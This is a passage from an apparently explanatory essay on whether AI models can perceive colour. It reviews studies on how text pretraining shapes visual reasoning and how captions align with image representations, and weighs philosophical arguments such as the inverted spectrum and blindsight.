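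Han and colleagues gave the same visual training to language models trained on different amounts of text, from none to 100 billion tokens. Models trained on more text generally answered questions about pictures better. The kind of text also mattered. The researchers trained 16 models of equal size, each on one kind of text, and tested them on tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions. The best models, trained on material such as computer code, mathematics, or writing about art and food, scored above 42%.

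These results support the idea that text prepares a model for seeing, but the evidence is stronger for reasoning about pictures than for recognising green. Han and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason about images comes mainly from text such as code and mathematics, while perception depends more on the image encoder and the visual training. A small amount of text describing the visual world was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. The researchers also showed that models can exploit language to get through visual tests, so some correct answers may not depend on the picture. The models also had help beyond the million pairs, because the standard encoder had already learned from captioned images.

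A text-only model's representations of descriptions can also become more like an image encoder's representations of the matching pictures. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models captions from Wikipedia and asked them to imagine seeing what each one described. They gave the matching pictures to an image encoder trained without captions. For each item, they measured what fraction of its nearest neighbours were the same in both systems. If three of the ten captions closest to a lettuce caption matched pictures among the ten closest to the lettuce photo, the score would be 0.3.

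Telling the model to "see" brought the two systems closer together, and telling it to "hear" moved it closer to an encoder trained on sounds. Given a caption that named a rice dish, nasi goreng Pattaya, one model told to "see" wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce. The caption's nearest neighbours, which had included a lizard and a cultural centre, then became other foods. Removing the sensory words from the model's text reduced the match, and adding random visual words to captions also reduced it, so the model had to supply details that suited the scene.

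In another test, a text-only model answered questions about pictures using captions written by a vision-language model. Asking the text-only model to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. It still depended on another system to look at the pictures, as the farmer's robot depends on the farmer. Wang and colleagues themselves write that language contains descriptions but not sensations.

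### Whether a camera gives the robot experience

With a camera and a way to learn from examples, the robot recognises green and comes closer to passing Harnad's T3. But a sceptic can say it is just a more elaborate colour meter, whose camera produces numbers and whose classifier labels them.

Mohan and colleagues' agent makes this worry more precise. It stores a colour as average amounts of red, green and blue, and names a new one by finding similar examples. If a technician swapped the red and green wires before anyone taught it, a green leaf that would have been stored as (46, 139, 87) would be stored as (139, 46, 87), and every other colour would have its red and green values swapped too. The distances between colours would stay the same, so the agent would learn colour words equally well and give the same answers. What it learns doesn't seem to require green to look any particular way,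 or to look like anything at all.

A defender can reply that this is the inverted spectrum puzzle again, and nobody concludes from it that the two men see nothing. If human experience comes from how the brain organises and uses such signals, a machine organised in the right way might have it too.

Recognition doesn't guarantee experience even in people. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to lights or guess their colour better than chance while insisting that they see nothing. This condition, called blindsight, counts against assuming that every machine that classifies colours correctly also sees them. Defenders of machine experience can reply that these patients usually respond only when someone asks them to guess, and can't use what they detect the way people normally use what they see.

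The dispute is therefore mostly about machines that do more with an image than classify it. Schubert's sunglasses gave Alice only sentences, but Han and colleagues' models represent a picture as 576 separate items, and SECURE stores detailed features that it can use to compare two apples. Neither clearly has the constantly updated model of the scene that Schubert thinks experience may require. Chalmers doubts that processing image files is enough, while a functionalist would ask what else the machine does with the image. A vision-language model's statement that it sees green would be weak evidence that it does, because it learned to talk about seeing from people who can see.
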